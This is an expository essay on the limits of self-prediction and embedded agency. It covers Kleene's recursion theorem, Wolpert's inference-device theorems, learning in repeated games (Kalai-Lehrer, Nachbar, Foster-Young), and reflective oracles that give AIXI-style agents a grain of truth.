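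Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this trick is general. By his second recursion theorem, for any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns a program x into "print x", then e prints itself. It could also turn x into "count the characters in x", or into "forecast the weather in a world containing a computer that runs x". In each case, some program does this with its own code in place of x. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) remarks that Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program long before anyone built a computer. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same theorem to derive John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a design for a machine that builds copies of itself. There, f turns x into "build the machine that x describes".

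Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, applies the theorem to a whole universe. He assumes that a computer given enough information about the universe's present state could calculate anything we might later measure, and that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program, with memory its users can always extend. He proves that such a universe can contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including itself.

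The nested simulations exist in this case, but they are harmless because the simulation runs more slowly than the universe. Suppose each simulated minute takes two real ones. After 64 minutes, the simulated universe has reached minute 32, the simulation inside it has reached minute 16, the next has reached minute 8, and so on down to a computer that has barely started. There are therefore only finitely many levels at any moment. The outer computer does no extra work for the inner levels, since simulating the universe already includes simulating every computer in it.

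Wolpert's result refutes the claim that simulating the universe from within is impossible in principle, but he doesn't investigate whether our own laws of physics permit a computer that could do it. The result is of little use to an agent that wants forecasts, because a simulation that lags behind the universe only reproduces what has already happened.

### Descriptions smaller than the world

The slogan also relies on the agent being smaller than its world, but an exact description of a repetitive world can be much smaller than the world itself.

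A world could be a row of a million cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The agent's memory takes up the middle 10,000 cells, and the rest alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. The memory could hold a program that prints 495,000 alternating digits, then its own text padded with zeros to 10,000 cells, then another 495,000 alternating digits. This program would fit because it needs only a few thousand bits. The memory, which is 1% of the world, would then contain an exact description of every cell, including its own.

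In an online forum discussion of MIRI's argument, a commenter gave a general way to fit a description of the world inside the world, which is to leave a hole for the description, compress everything else, and put the compressed data in the hole. The compression method only has to work on the actual world and others like it, not on every conceivable world.

The same commenter questioned whether it is clear that the agent is smaller than the world, or the reverse. An agent's model of the world can represent the agent by a different program that behaves the same way. Suppose a self-driving car runs a very long program, but the rest of the town only ever sees it stop at red lights and go at green ones. A model of the town can represent the car by that one-line rule. The long program can then contain the whole model of the town, car included, without containing itself. The commenter granted that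 MIRI's qualifier "in every detail" matters here, since the one-line rule leaves out the contents of the car's memory, but doubted that defining the phrase would be enough to make the argument clear.

An agent's hypotheses only have to account for its observations, so it needs those missing details only if they affect what it observes. The contents of its memory affect its observations only if something outside the agent responds to them, for example if heat from its chips disturbs a thermometer it reads. A hypothesis then has to account for the heat, but not necessarily for every bit that produced it.

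### Counting states

A sound version of the argument replaces "the world" with "every state the world could be in". A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, and a world of N bits that includes the memory has 2^N. If N is larger than n, each state of the memory is compatible with 2^(N−n) states of the world but can exactly record only one of them.

Suppose an agent has a 3-bit memory in an 8-bit world. The 5 bits outside the memory can be arranged in 32 ways, but the memory has only 8 states. Even if the agent could inspect everything outside before setting its memory, it could give a separate record to only 8 of the 32 arrangements. If the arrangement is random, the agent ends up with a correct record at most a quarter of the time. If the memory is 100 bits smaller than the rest of the world, that probability is at most 1 in 2^100. The row of alternating cells was therefore a very rare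 case, since a 10,000-bit memory can describe at most one in 2^980,000 of the possible arrangements of the 990,000 cells outside it.

This argument doesn't depend on how fast the agent computes or how clever its coding is. Part of the argument would not apply to an agent with more than half of the world's bits, which could keep a full copy of everything outside itself, but no agent we know of has that many.

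Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves a similar result for physical systems in general. No observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. Two different states of the whole system can leave the observer's own part in exactly the same condition, so the observer cannot tell them apart, though some other states may still be recognizable. As a corollary, observers cannot measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. Because the theorem concerns present states, it applies even to an observer who never tries to forecast anything.

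### An agent inside the Game of Life

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, formally model an agent that is part of its environment. Their example environment is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets the new color of every cell from its current color and those of its eight neighbors. People have built patterns in the grid that work as general-purpose computers, so the grid can run an agent.

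The agent occupies a finite set of cells. Some are its inputs, some are its outputs, and the rest hold its internal state. Only the rule of the grid runs the agent. If the agent's input cells include every outside cell that can affect its internal state over one step of its operation, then the usual model of an agent exchanging actions and observations with a partly hidden environment holds exactly. The separation between agent and environment can then be proved rather than assumed.

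Another proposition is that the size of an agent's internal state space limits its capacity, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can never produce. The proof is a counting argument. For example, an agent whose internal state consists of ten black-or-white cells has 1,024 possible states. If its input stays the same, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself forever. It therefore cannot output a 1 on every 2,000th step and a 0 on all the others.

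The same limit applies to forecasting. Suppose a ten-cell agent watches a sequence that has a 1 after every 1,999 zeros. When the next 1 is due, the agent must be in a state it was in earlier in the same run of zeros, when the right forecast was another 0. It cannot tell the two occasions apart. Adding an eleventh cell would fix this, but some longer cycle would defeat the larger agent.

Lewandowski and colleagues also mention that an agent made of cells cannot be arbitrarily small, and that the grid may need several steps to simulate one step of the agent. So the agent generally can't observe its world at the finest scale or follow it at full speed.

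They conclude that such an agent should never settle on a fixed solution, and they propose a measure called interactivity, which is high when an agent's behavior is complex but predictable from its past behavior. In their experiment, the agent sees only its own actions. One part learns to forecast those actions, and another part, the policy, chooses them. Training rewards the policy when a frozen copy of the forecaster predicts badly while a copy that keeps learning predicts well. Policies built from linear layers sustained this difference by producing actions in a slowly changing wave, while policies with a standard nonlinearity collapsed. The networks had at most four layers, and the researchers suspect that unstable training explains part of the difference between the two kinds of policy. The linear policies resemble a weaker version of Putnam's construction, because they defeat a forecaster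 that has stopped learning but not one that continues.

The proposition on capacity restricts what the agent can do, but it does not settle which worlds the agent's prior can include. Every state in this model has only finitely many non-blank cells, so we can number all the states and give the kth one a weight of 2^−k. Every state then has a positive prior probability, though no agent in the grid could record them all.

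Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* had already placed an AIXI-style agent inside its environment in 2012. MIRI objects that it defines an agent's intelligence from the point of view of a superintelligent designer, who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. That designer can have a prior containing the true world because the designer is not in that world. The approach can determine which agent an outsider should choose, but it leaves open what the agent should believe. Lewandowski and colleagues object instead that Orseau and Ring did not consider learning with limited capacity. The model Lewandowski and colleagues propose has no outside designer, but it also has no theory of belief.

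### Announcing one's own next move

An agent may know its own program completely and still be unable to say what the program will do. Consider a machine that works in three steps:

1. It calculates a forecast of its next output, which will be 0 or 1.
2. It announces the forecast.
3. It reads the announcement and outputs the other digit.

No forecast in step 1 can be right, however much computing power the machine has, even if it can read its own source code. By Kleene's theorem, for any forecaster there is a program that obtains its own code, passes it to the forecaster, waits for the predicted digit and prints the other one. A forecaster that always answers is wrong about this program. If the forecaster tries to find the answer by running the program, the program calls the forecaster again with the same question and neither ever finishes, so there is an infinite regress in running the program,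 though not in storing it.

The contradiction depends on step 3. A machine that reads its announcement and then does what it announced is always right, and one that may toss a coin can correctly announce a probability of 1/2. A forecast can also allow for its own influence. If a pollster knows that election turnout will be 50% plus a fifth of whatever figure she announces, she can announce 62.5% and be right. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, makes this point against earlier writers, one of whom had claimed that a prediction about someone's future cannot account for the effect of that person learning it. He replies that control theory refutes this, since engineers routinely plan for such effects.

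Karl Popper brought self-prediction into physics in 1950, when he argued against Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that an intellect that knew every force and position in nature at one moment could see the entire future. One of Popper's arguments, which appears in the *London Review of Books* review of his later book *The Open Universe*, is that tiny differences in starting conditions can grow arbitrarily large, so we cannot work out how precisely we would need to know the present. That argument depends on how the particular system behaves. Another argument, that no calculator can predict its own future, would apply even to a perfectly regular universe. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a calculator can correctly predict that its display will still show a 7 in a minute if it then leaves the display alone. But no calculator can correctly answer every question about its own future.

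### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turned this into a theorem about any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers. He describes a device by two facts about the history of the universe: how someone set it up, and whether it answered yes or no. The device infers a quantity, such as whether the sky is clear or cloudy at noon, if for each possible value there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "does the quantity have this value?" The guarantee must hold in every history consistent with the laws of physics and that setup. The definition is generous because it counts even answers that are right by accident.

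For every device there is some quantity it cannot infer, such as whether its own answer is "no". If the device answers "yes", its answer is not "no", so it is wrong. If it answers "no", its answer is "no", so it is wrong again. Wolpert admits that the proof is almost trivial, and says its consequences are what make it interesting. The argument does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limits on computing power. It holds in a universe with finitely many possible histories, and would hold even for a device that could solve problems no computer can. It also holds if the device answers after the event it is meant to predict.

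Laplace could try to get round this by building a second device to infer what the first cannot. That can work for the particular quantity, but the two devices, together with anything that chooses between them, form a new device, and there is something that it cannot infer either. Wolpert also points out that his devices don't need to be able to refer to themselves. The limit therefore applies even to devices with no self-model, so it can't result from the self-model being too big.

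His theorem about two devices is more surprising. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice is answering yes, and at the same time ask Alice whether Bob is answering no. There are four possible outcomes:

| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | right | wrong |

Exactly one of the two devices is right in every case. So two devices cannot infer each other, provided that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Without this condition mutual inference is possible, because that pair of questions might never be asked together. Among any number of devices that meet the condition, at most one can infer all the others. Wolpert also defines strong inference, which roughly means that one device can emulate another and answer correctly about its output for any setup.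 No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not the condition holds.

These theorems concern guaranteed correctness, and Wolpert shows that the results change a good deal if answers only have to be probably right. Suppose two devices, Bob and Alice, are each asked one of two questions: whether the other is answering yes, or whether the other is answering no. Both can be right if they get the same question, but not if they get different ones. Wolpert constructs a probability distribution in which every combination of questions can occur but the two questions rarely differ. If they differ 4% of the time, each device scores about 0.98 on his scale, where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. Making such cases rarer brings both scores as close to 1 as we like.

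If instead a separate fair coin picks each question, the questions conflict half the time, and Wolpert proves that the product of the two scores cannot exceed 1/4. Both devices could score 1/2, for example. The result therefore limits mutual prediction severely when something outside the devices chooses the questions independently, but hardly at all when the questions are correlated in the right way.

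Neither version rules out realizability. Bob can have a complete and correct description of how he and Alice are wired, give it a high prior probability, and still be unable to answer his question when the questions conflict. The lamp wired to the agent's own announcement was a similar case.

### The right law with an unknown starting state

The counting argument and Breuer's theorem show that an agent can't know the world's exact state, but it can still have a prior that contains the true world. Suppose an agent in the Game of Life knows the grid's rule and knows that everything is blank beyond 1,000 nearby cells it can't see. It can treat each unseen cell as black or white with probability 1/2. This prior takes one line to write down and gives every possible pattern of the unseen cells, including the real one, a probability of 2^−1000. If the agent were also unsure of the rule and gave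 the true one a prior weight of 1/1024, the true world would have a weight of 2^−1010. That is above zero, so the prior is realizable, and the agent's total log loss will never exceed 1,010 bits.

The hypothesis must also describe the agent's own cells. They hold the agent's program, which can obtain its own text by Kleene's recursion theorem. The full hypothesis is small enough for the agent to store, since it consists only of the grid's rule, the program in the agent's cells, and a random pattern in the cells the agent can't see.

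With 10^30 unseen cells, a cap of 10^30 bits on the agent's total loss would be useless, because the agent will only ever see a few billion digits. We can instead compare the agent with someone who is certain of the rule but knows no more than the agent about the unseen pattern. The agent's prior treats "this rule, with a random pattern out of sight" as a single hypothesis with a weight of 1/1024, so the agent's total loss is at most ten bits more than that person's. If the unseen pattern did arise by chance, this hypothesis is the true environment, and the agent's prior included it from the start.

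The agent can write down the true hypothesis, but MIRI's definition of a Bayesian also requires it to predict the next observation from that hypothesis. Even in the smaller example, the direct method would be to run the rule on up to 2^1000 patterns, each of which includes the agent's own circuits making that same prediction.

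## An opponent who reasons as well as the agent

In a game, the agent's environment contains another player, who gains by predicting the agent. In matching pennies, the standard example, Maya and Dev each choose heads or tails and show their pennies at the same time. Maya wins if the pennies match, and Dev wins if they differ. Each cell of the table gives Maya's payoff and then Dev's.

| | Dev: heads | Dev: tails |
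|---|---|---|
| **Maya: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Maya: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

They play once a day forever. Each sees the other's penny after every round and tries to maximize expected total payoff, with later rounds counting for less. A strategy is a rule that gives a probability of playing heads after every possible history of play. Maya's environment is the payoff table and Dev's strategy, so her prior has a grain of truth only if it gives Dev's actual strategy a probability above zero.

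### When each player runs the other's program

Suppose both players are programs, and each has the other's code. Maya's program runs Dev's to find out his move and then copies it. Dev's program runs Maya's and plays the opposite. Maya's program therefore starts Dev's, which starts Maya's, which starts Dev's again, and so on, so neither ever plays a penny. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by guessing what Westley expects him to guess.

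A time limit ends the regress but doesn't let both players succeed. Suppose each program gives up after a set number of steps and plays heads. If Dev's limit is much longer than Maya's, his program can run hers until it gives up and plays heads, then play tails, so Dev wins every round. If the limits are equal, both programs give up and play heads, so Maya wins every round. Dev would then do better to have his program play tails when it gives up, but if he made that change, Maya would want to make it too.

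Unlimited speed would not help, because Maya's move would have to match Dev's while Dev's differed from hers, and no pair of fixed moves does both. The game theorist Ken Binmore studied this problem in the 1980s, using procedures that read a description of the opponent's procedure and then choose a move. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) explains that no such procedure is best against every opponent in matching pennies. The same can be true even in games where some pair of fixed moves suits both players, because there are so many possible opponents.

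### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Game theorists usually assume that players can't read each other's code. Each player starts with a prior over the other's strategies and updates it as the game goes on. The question is whether they end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could expect a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy.

In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin every round. With any other strategies, at least one player would gain by changing. If Dev played heads 60% of the time, for example, Maya would expect 0.2 per round from heads and −0.2 from tails, so she would always play heads. Dev would then switch to tails.

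In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied repeated games in which each player knows their own payoffs, but not necessarily the other's, and plays a best reply to their own prior. They proved that if both priors contain a grain of truth, the players will eventually predict the future of the game accurately, and their play will come close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

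Accurate prediction follows from the merging-of-opinions theorem. Equilibrium follows because a best reply to a nearly correct forecast is nearly a best reply to what the other player does. Players may still be wrong about how the other would respond to moves that nobody makes, so Kalai and Lehrer construct an equilibrium that produces nearly the same play.

By the theorem, two such players in matching pennies end up playing as if they were tossing fair coins. This is surprising, because a Bayesian never needs to toss a coin. When two moves look equally good, either is a best reply, and otherwise only the better-looking move is. So the difficulty is finding priors that satisfy the theorem's assumption.

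### A small class that contains its own best replies

Kalai and Lehrer gave an example of such priors in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each round counts 90% as much as the one before.

A grim-trigger strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. For example, g₄ cooperates for four rounds and defects from the fifth. The class contains g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, plus g∞, which never defects first. Each player's prior gives every strategy in the class a positive probability.

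A best reply to any such prior is also in the class. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect as well. Before that, both players have always cooperated, so a player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. Each choice is a strategy in the class. For example, if Maya is almost certain that Dev is playing g₅, her best reply is g₄, which first defects in round 5, one round before he would.

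Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and the theorem applies. They either cooperate forever or reach a point after which both defect forever. If Maya plays g₄ and Dev plays g₉, Maya never learns that Dev would have waited until round 10 to defect, but she correctly predicts that he will defect from round 6 on.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding a single strategy, tit-for-tat, breaks this property. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose Maya is about 80% sure that Dev always defects and about 20% sure that he plays tit-for-tat. Her best reply is to defect in round 1 and, if Dev cooperated, to cooperate from round 2 on, which wins back a tit-for-tat player. No grim-trigger strategy returns to cooperation after a defection, and tit-for-tat never defects first, so her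 best reply is outside the enlarged class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. AIXI facing a second AIXI has the same problem.

### Three strategies for matching pennies

Nachbar gives an example in matching pennies. The class contains three strategies: toss a fair coin every round, always play heads, and always play tails. If both players used strategies from this class, each would learn to predict the other. Suppose both give the coin a prior of 0.5, always heads 0.3 and always tails 0.2. The game then goes like this:

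| Round | Maya's probability that Dev plays heads | Maya plays | Dev's probability that Maya plays heads | Dev plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | heads | 55% | tails | Dev |
| 2 | 28% | tails | 77% | tails | Maya |
| 3 | 19% | tails | 50% | tails | Maya |
| 4 | 12% | tails | 50% | tails | Maya |

After two rounds, Dev has seen Maya play both heads and tails, which rules out everything in his class except the fair coin. He then thinks all his moves are equally good, so he keeps playing tails, which is a best reply to his beliefs. Maya also keeps playing tails and wins every round from the second on. Dev never changes his mind, because a sequence of tails is as likely under a fair coin as any other sequence of the same length.

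Neither player's actual strategy is in the class, because a best reply has to use what the player learns and none of the class's three strategies reacts to anything. Maya plays heads first, then repeats Dev's first move forever, and Dev plays tails first, then plays the opposite of Maya's first move forever.

If both players tossed coins, both priors would have a grain of truth, but tossing a coin is not a best reply to these priors. It is a best reply for Maya only if she gives probability zero both to Dev always playing heads and to Dev always playing tails, because otherwise she can expect to gain by watching him and reacting. So the players reach equilibrium only if they are certain of it before the first round, and then they have nothing to learn.

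### Nachbar's four conditions

John Nachbar proved, in papers published in 1997 and 2005, that a larger class does not solve the problem. Wyeth and colleagues summarize his result as four conditions that no class of strategies can meet together:

- **Learnability:** Each player learns to predict the other whenever both use strategies from the class.
- **Caution and symmetry:** If a strategy is in the class, so are simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. The players' classes mirror each other.
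- **Purity:** For every strategy in the class that randomizes, there is a deterministic one in the class that only makes moves to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some small fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** Each player always has a best reply, or something very close to one, in the class.

The theorem covers games in which no move is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player can guarantee more by randomizing than by any fixed move. In matching pennies, flipping a coin guarantees an average payoff of 0, while a fixed move can lose 1 every round.

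For exact best replies in matching pennies, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take any strategy in Maya's class. By purity, the class also contains a deterministic strategy, s, that only makes moves the original strategy might make.
2. By caution and symmetry, Dev's class contains the strategy "work out what s would play and play the opposite". Given a program for s, this takes only a few more lines of code.
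3. By learnability, if Maya plays s against this strategy, she eventually predicts that she will lose every round.
4. At that point she would do better by tossing a coin. A strategy is a best reply to a prior only if it remains one after every history that the prior considers possible, so s was never a best reply to Maya's prior.
5. If the original strategy were a best reply, s would be one too, because randomizing can only be optimal between equally good moves. So the original strategy is not a best reply either, and consistency fails.

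Dev doesn't have to use the strategy in step 2. The argument needs only that Maya's prior lets her learn to predict it.

Some classes meet three of the conditions. The class of all strategies includes every best reply, but nobody can learn to predict every member, because for any forecasting rule, computable or not, Putnam's construction produces a strategy that the rule fails to predict. The class of all strategies up to some level of complexity is learnable, but a best reply must use everything a player might learn, which makes it more complex than the limit allows. Raising the limit makes the best replies more complex as well, so they still exceed it.

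In fictitious play, a learning model from 1951, each player assumes that the opponent's strategy belongs to the class that plays heads with a fixed probability regardless of history. Each player estimates that probability from past frequencies, much as Laplace's rule does, and plays a best reply. Players who do this react to history, so their own strategies are outside the class. In matching pennies this does little harm. Each player comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, and all four combinations of moves occur equally often in the long run, although neither player randomizes. In some games with more moves or more players, though, play cycles in a pattern that an outside analyst can easily see but the players never notice.

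Nachbar considers whether players could avoid this kind of naivety by following the principle that a player should believe any strategy optimal for her is possible for her opponent. His example is a version of the game Chicken. If the two players make the same move, they get either 0 each or 1 each. If they make different moves, one gets 9 and the other gets 10. Suppose Maya follows a deterministic strategy and considers it possible that her opponent follows the same one. If she could learn to predict such an opponent, she would foresee that they will always make the same move and that she should switch, so her strategy was not a best reply. No prior satisfies the principle in this strong form, so every optimizing player in this game fails to allow properly for an opponent who thinks the same way.

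Nachbar claims "only that failure cannot be ruled out", not that learning must fail in practice or is even likely to. The players might happen to use strategies that their priors cover, but his theorem shows that being cautious about what the opponent might do does not guarantee this.

### Slightly different payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion without assuming anything about the players' priors. They replace the money in matching pennies with small prizes, such as an ice cream cone, so neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. In their theorem, nature adds a small random amount to every payoff once, before the game starts, and each player sees only their own payoffs.

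Suppose Maya's payoffs are 1.03 when both play heads, 0.98 when both play tails, −0.99 when she plays heads and Dev plays tails, and −1.02 when she plays tails and Dev plays heads. If she thinks Dev will play heads with probability 1/2, her expected payoff is 0.02 for heads and −0.02 for tails, so she plays heads for certain. She would randomize only if both moves had the same expected payoff, which requires her to think Dev will play heads with probability exactly 197/402, or about 0.49.

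Her forecast will almost certainly not equal that number. It depends on her prior and the moves both players have seen, and only finitely many histories could have occurred before any given round, so only finitely many forecasts are possible. Her payoffs could have been any real numbers within a small range, and she learns nothing about Dev from them, so they don't affect her forecasts. The probability that one of the possible forecasts makes her exactly indifferent is therefore zero, and the same is true of Dev.

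Suppose for now that both players care only about the current round. Neither ever randomizes, so one of them is certain to lose each round. If both play heads, Dev loses. He chose heads because he thought Maya was at least about as likely to play tails, when in fact she was certain to play heads. His forecast was therefore off by about one half or more. If he had predicted her correctly, he would have played tails and won, and Maya's forecast would have been the bad one. So in every round at least one player is badly wrong about the other.

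The argument is harder for players who care about the future, since they might settle into a predictable pattern without randomizing. Foster and Young show that such a pattern can't last if both players predict well. Each player can secure an average payoff of about 0 by tossing a coin, and the two payoffs add up to about 0, so two accurate forecasters must each expect about 0. If Maya's next move were nearly certain, Dev could win that round and toss a coin from then on, earning noticeably more than 0. So both players would have to randomize for many rounds in a row. Maya would then have to be exactly indifferent between playing heads in all of those rounds and playing tails in all of them, which again has probability zero.

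The theorem in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* covers any learning rule based on observed moves, Bayesian or not, and any degree of patience short of valuing all future rounds equally. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. Learning to predict requires only that the average squared error go to zero, so a player who learns can still make occasional bad forecasts. The preprint's abstract describes large errors in almost every period, but the published abstract claims them only for "a positive fraction of the time", which fits the theorem better for patient players.

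Suppose both players have the best possible beliefs, meaning that they know how nature drew the payoffs and reason correctly from that. Their forecasts can become right on average over all the opponents they might have faced, but they will still be wrong about almost every individual opponent. To an outside observer, the players' average behavior might look just like an equilibrium.

### Why two priors can conflict

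If a lone predictor's hypothesis class leaves out the sequence it faces, a designer can add that sequence, and the world need not change in response. With two players, adding a hypothesis to Maya's prior changes her forecasts and so may change her strategy, which is part of the world that Dev's prior has to contain. Foster and Young put no limit on the players' computing power, so a bigger computer would not help either.

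Their theorem rules out that both players optimize and both have a grain of truth. If they did, both would learn to predict, by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but one of them almost surely would not, by Foster and Young's. One player can still be right. In the three-strategy game, Dev played tails in every round, exactly as "always tails" would, so Maya's prior gave a positive probability to everything he did, even though it gave his actual strategy no weight. She learned to predict him perfectly. No argument of this kind shows that a particular agent facing an opponent can't have a realizable prior.

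### Ways out

Maya's case suggests replacing the grain of truth with a weaker condition. Kalai and Lehrer's result needs only absolute continuity, and later work found even weaker conditions. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, an online post, is therefore wrong to suggest that learning fails whenever the grain of truth is missing. But weaker conditions do little to avoid the impossibility theorems. Nachbar's learnability condition requires accurate forecasts of only a finite number of upcoming rounds, and Foster and Young show that at least one player cannot make even forecasts with occasional large errors.

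Allowing approximate optimization weakens Foster and Young's result more than Nachbar's. If Maya and Dev both tossed a fair coin whenever their two moves were within 0.05 of each other in value, each would give up at most 0.05 per round. With payoffs like Maya's above, both could forecast 1/2 and both would be right. Nachbar's conflict still holds for near-best replies, at least for impatient players whose class contains every program that can toss coins. Wyeth and colleagues also object that Foster and Young perturb payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, which doesn't fit a setting in which a program computes everything. If only countably many payoffs are possible, an exact tie can have positive probability.

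Real opponents may also not draw on such wide classes. Nachbar's proof needs Maya to take seriously an opponent who does the opposite of whatever her own strategy would do. Most people she could meet would not do this, so a prior that left out such opponents would usually predict well. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of someone who has noticed that their opponent in rock-paper-scissors usually plays rock. It makes sense for that person to play paper instead of randomizing as the equilibrium requires. They also expect people to model each other as having roughly equal computing power, and they expect that real reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere.

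Narrower classes have a drawback. Caution and symmetry fail only if the players ignore some trivial variations on strategies they do consider, and they have to ignore the right ones. Nachbar concludes that the players must have done much of the work of reaching equilibrium before they start learning. Canning's 1992 work on Binmore's procedures has a similar implication. In many games, players can each have a best procedure if they restrict themselves to a suitable set of procedures, but that set has a rule for choosing among equilibria built into it. Two people from the same culture may well share such a rule, but two agents built by different companies may not.

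The remaining option is to give up purity and let the class contain strategies that randomize in ways no deterministic member can imitate. Reflective oracles make this possible.

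## Copies of the agent and the reflective oracle

Suppose AIXI plays a game against another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the first AIXI's hypothesis class does not contain this environment, because no program can compute the second AIXI or approximate it from below.

The difficulty is that AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, and a program can only approximate those rewards with estimates that go up and down. Suppose that after a million steps the estimates are 0.51 for heads and 0.49 for tails. A short program that has printed nothing until then may print exactly the observations received so far, and adding its weight to the estimates may put tails ahead. No program can determine whether this will happen again, so none can predict AIXI's action with certainty.

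Leaving the true environment out of the prior sometimes does no harm. Suppose two identical AIXIs, with the same rule for breaking ties, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both start with an empty history and make the same first move, so they get the same reward and see the same thing, and their moves match forever. The hypothesis class contains a very short program that takes the agent's action as input and outputs the same action for the other player. This program predicts every move, so the agent's total log loss can't exceed the program's length.

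The problem arises when the players are in different positions. In matching pennies, one AIXI wins when the pennies match and the other wins when they differ. Their histories differ from the first round, and there may be no short rule connecting their moves.

### Why a halting oracle does not help

An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which determines whether any given program will ever finish. With one, a program could compute the Solomonoff prior's forecasts to any accuracy. We could therefore design a stronger AIXI that consults a halting oracle, and widen its hypothesis class to include every program that consults one.

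But the stronger AIXI has the same problem with a copy of itself. To average over the wider class, it has to know which programs halt when they can consult the halting oracle, and the halting oracle only answers questions about programs that can't. A stronger oracle would answer those questions, but the copy would use that oracle too, so it would always be outside the class the agent can average over.

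Putnam's construction works at each of these levels because an ordinary oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so one program can use the oracle to work out another's forecast and do the opposite.

### An oracle for programs that consult it

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. They called it a reflective oracle. A question to it consists of a program, an input and a probability p, and it asks whether the program prints a 1 on that input with probability greater than p. The program may toss coins as well as consult the oracle. If it always prints either a 0 or a 1, the rules are:

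- If the probability of a 1 is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability of a 1 is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability of a 1 is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule prevents contradictions. Leike and colleagues show this with a program that can obtain its own source code, by Kleene's theorem. The program queries the oracle about whether it prints a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

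Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program prints 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were less than 1/2, the program would print 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, and r would be 1. If r were greater than 1/2, the program would print 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer no, and r would be 0. Both cases are contradictions, so r must be 1/2. The program then prints 0 and 1 equally often, and the oracle's random answers are consistent with its rules.

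If the program instead queries the oracle about a probability of 0.7, the same reasoning shows that the program must print a 1 exactly 70% of the time, so the oracle answers yes 30% of the time.

This also ends the regress in matching pennies, where Maya's program ran Dev's, which ran Maya's, and so on. Each program now queries the oracle once and then makes its move. Suppose Maya's program queries whether Dev's plays heads with probability greater than 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes. Dev's program makes the same query about Maya's and plays tails if the answer is yes. If Dev were more likely to play heads, Maya would always play heads, so Dev would always play tails. If he were more likely to play tails, Maya would always play tails, so Dev would always play heads. The only consistent answers make both play heads half the time.

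Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle can treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. In the stricter definition that Wyeth and colleagues use, it must use one number in that range to answer every question about the program, which in effect divides the remaining 0.2 probability between the two outputs. The oracle's random answers hide some information, and Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use a reflective oracle to decide in general whether other programs finish.

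### A class that contains its own best agents

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a large hypothesis class that contains the Bayesian agents who use it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The class consists of every program that may toss coins and consult one particular reflective oracle, which fills in the missing probability for programs that don't always finish. It includes every computable environment.
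2. A program that consults the oracle can find the probabilities of any member of the class by repeated halving. It asks whether the probability of a 1 is greater than 1/2, then greater than 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to a range of 1/1024.
3. Such a program can therefore also forecast by the weighted average of the whole class, so the mixture is in the class.
4. The program can compute the expected reward of each action to any accuracy, because distant rewards count for very little.
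5. The program still has to choose an action, and if two actions are exactly equal in value, no finite accuracy will reveal it. So it describes to the oracle a second program, which prints a 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the difference between the two values. If the values are 0.62 and 0.58, this is 0.52. It asks whether that probability is greater than 1/2, and takes the first action if the answer is yes and the second if it is no. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal.
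6. The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore a program that consults the oracle, and any computable game played by such agents is an environment in the class.

An AIXI-style agent with this prior has a grain of truth when it faces another such agent, even if the two have different payoffs or prior weights.

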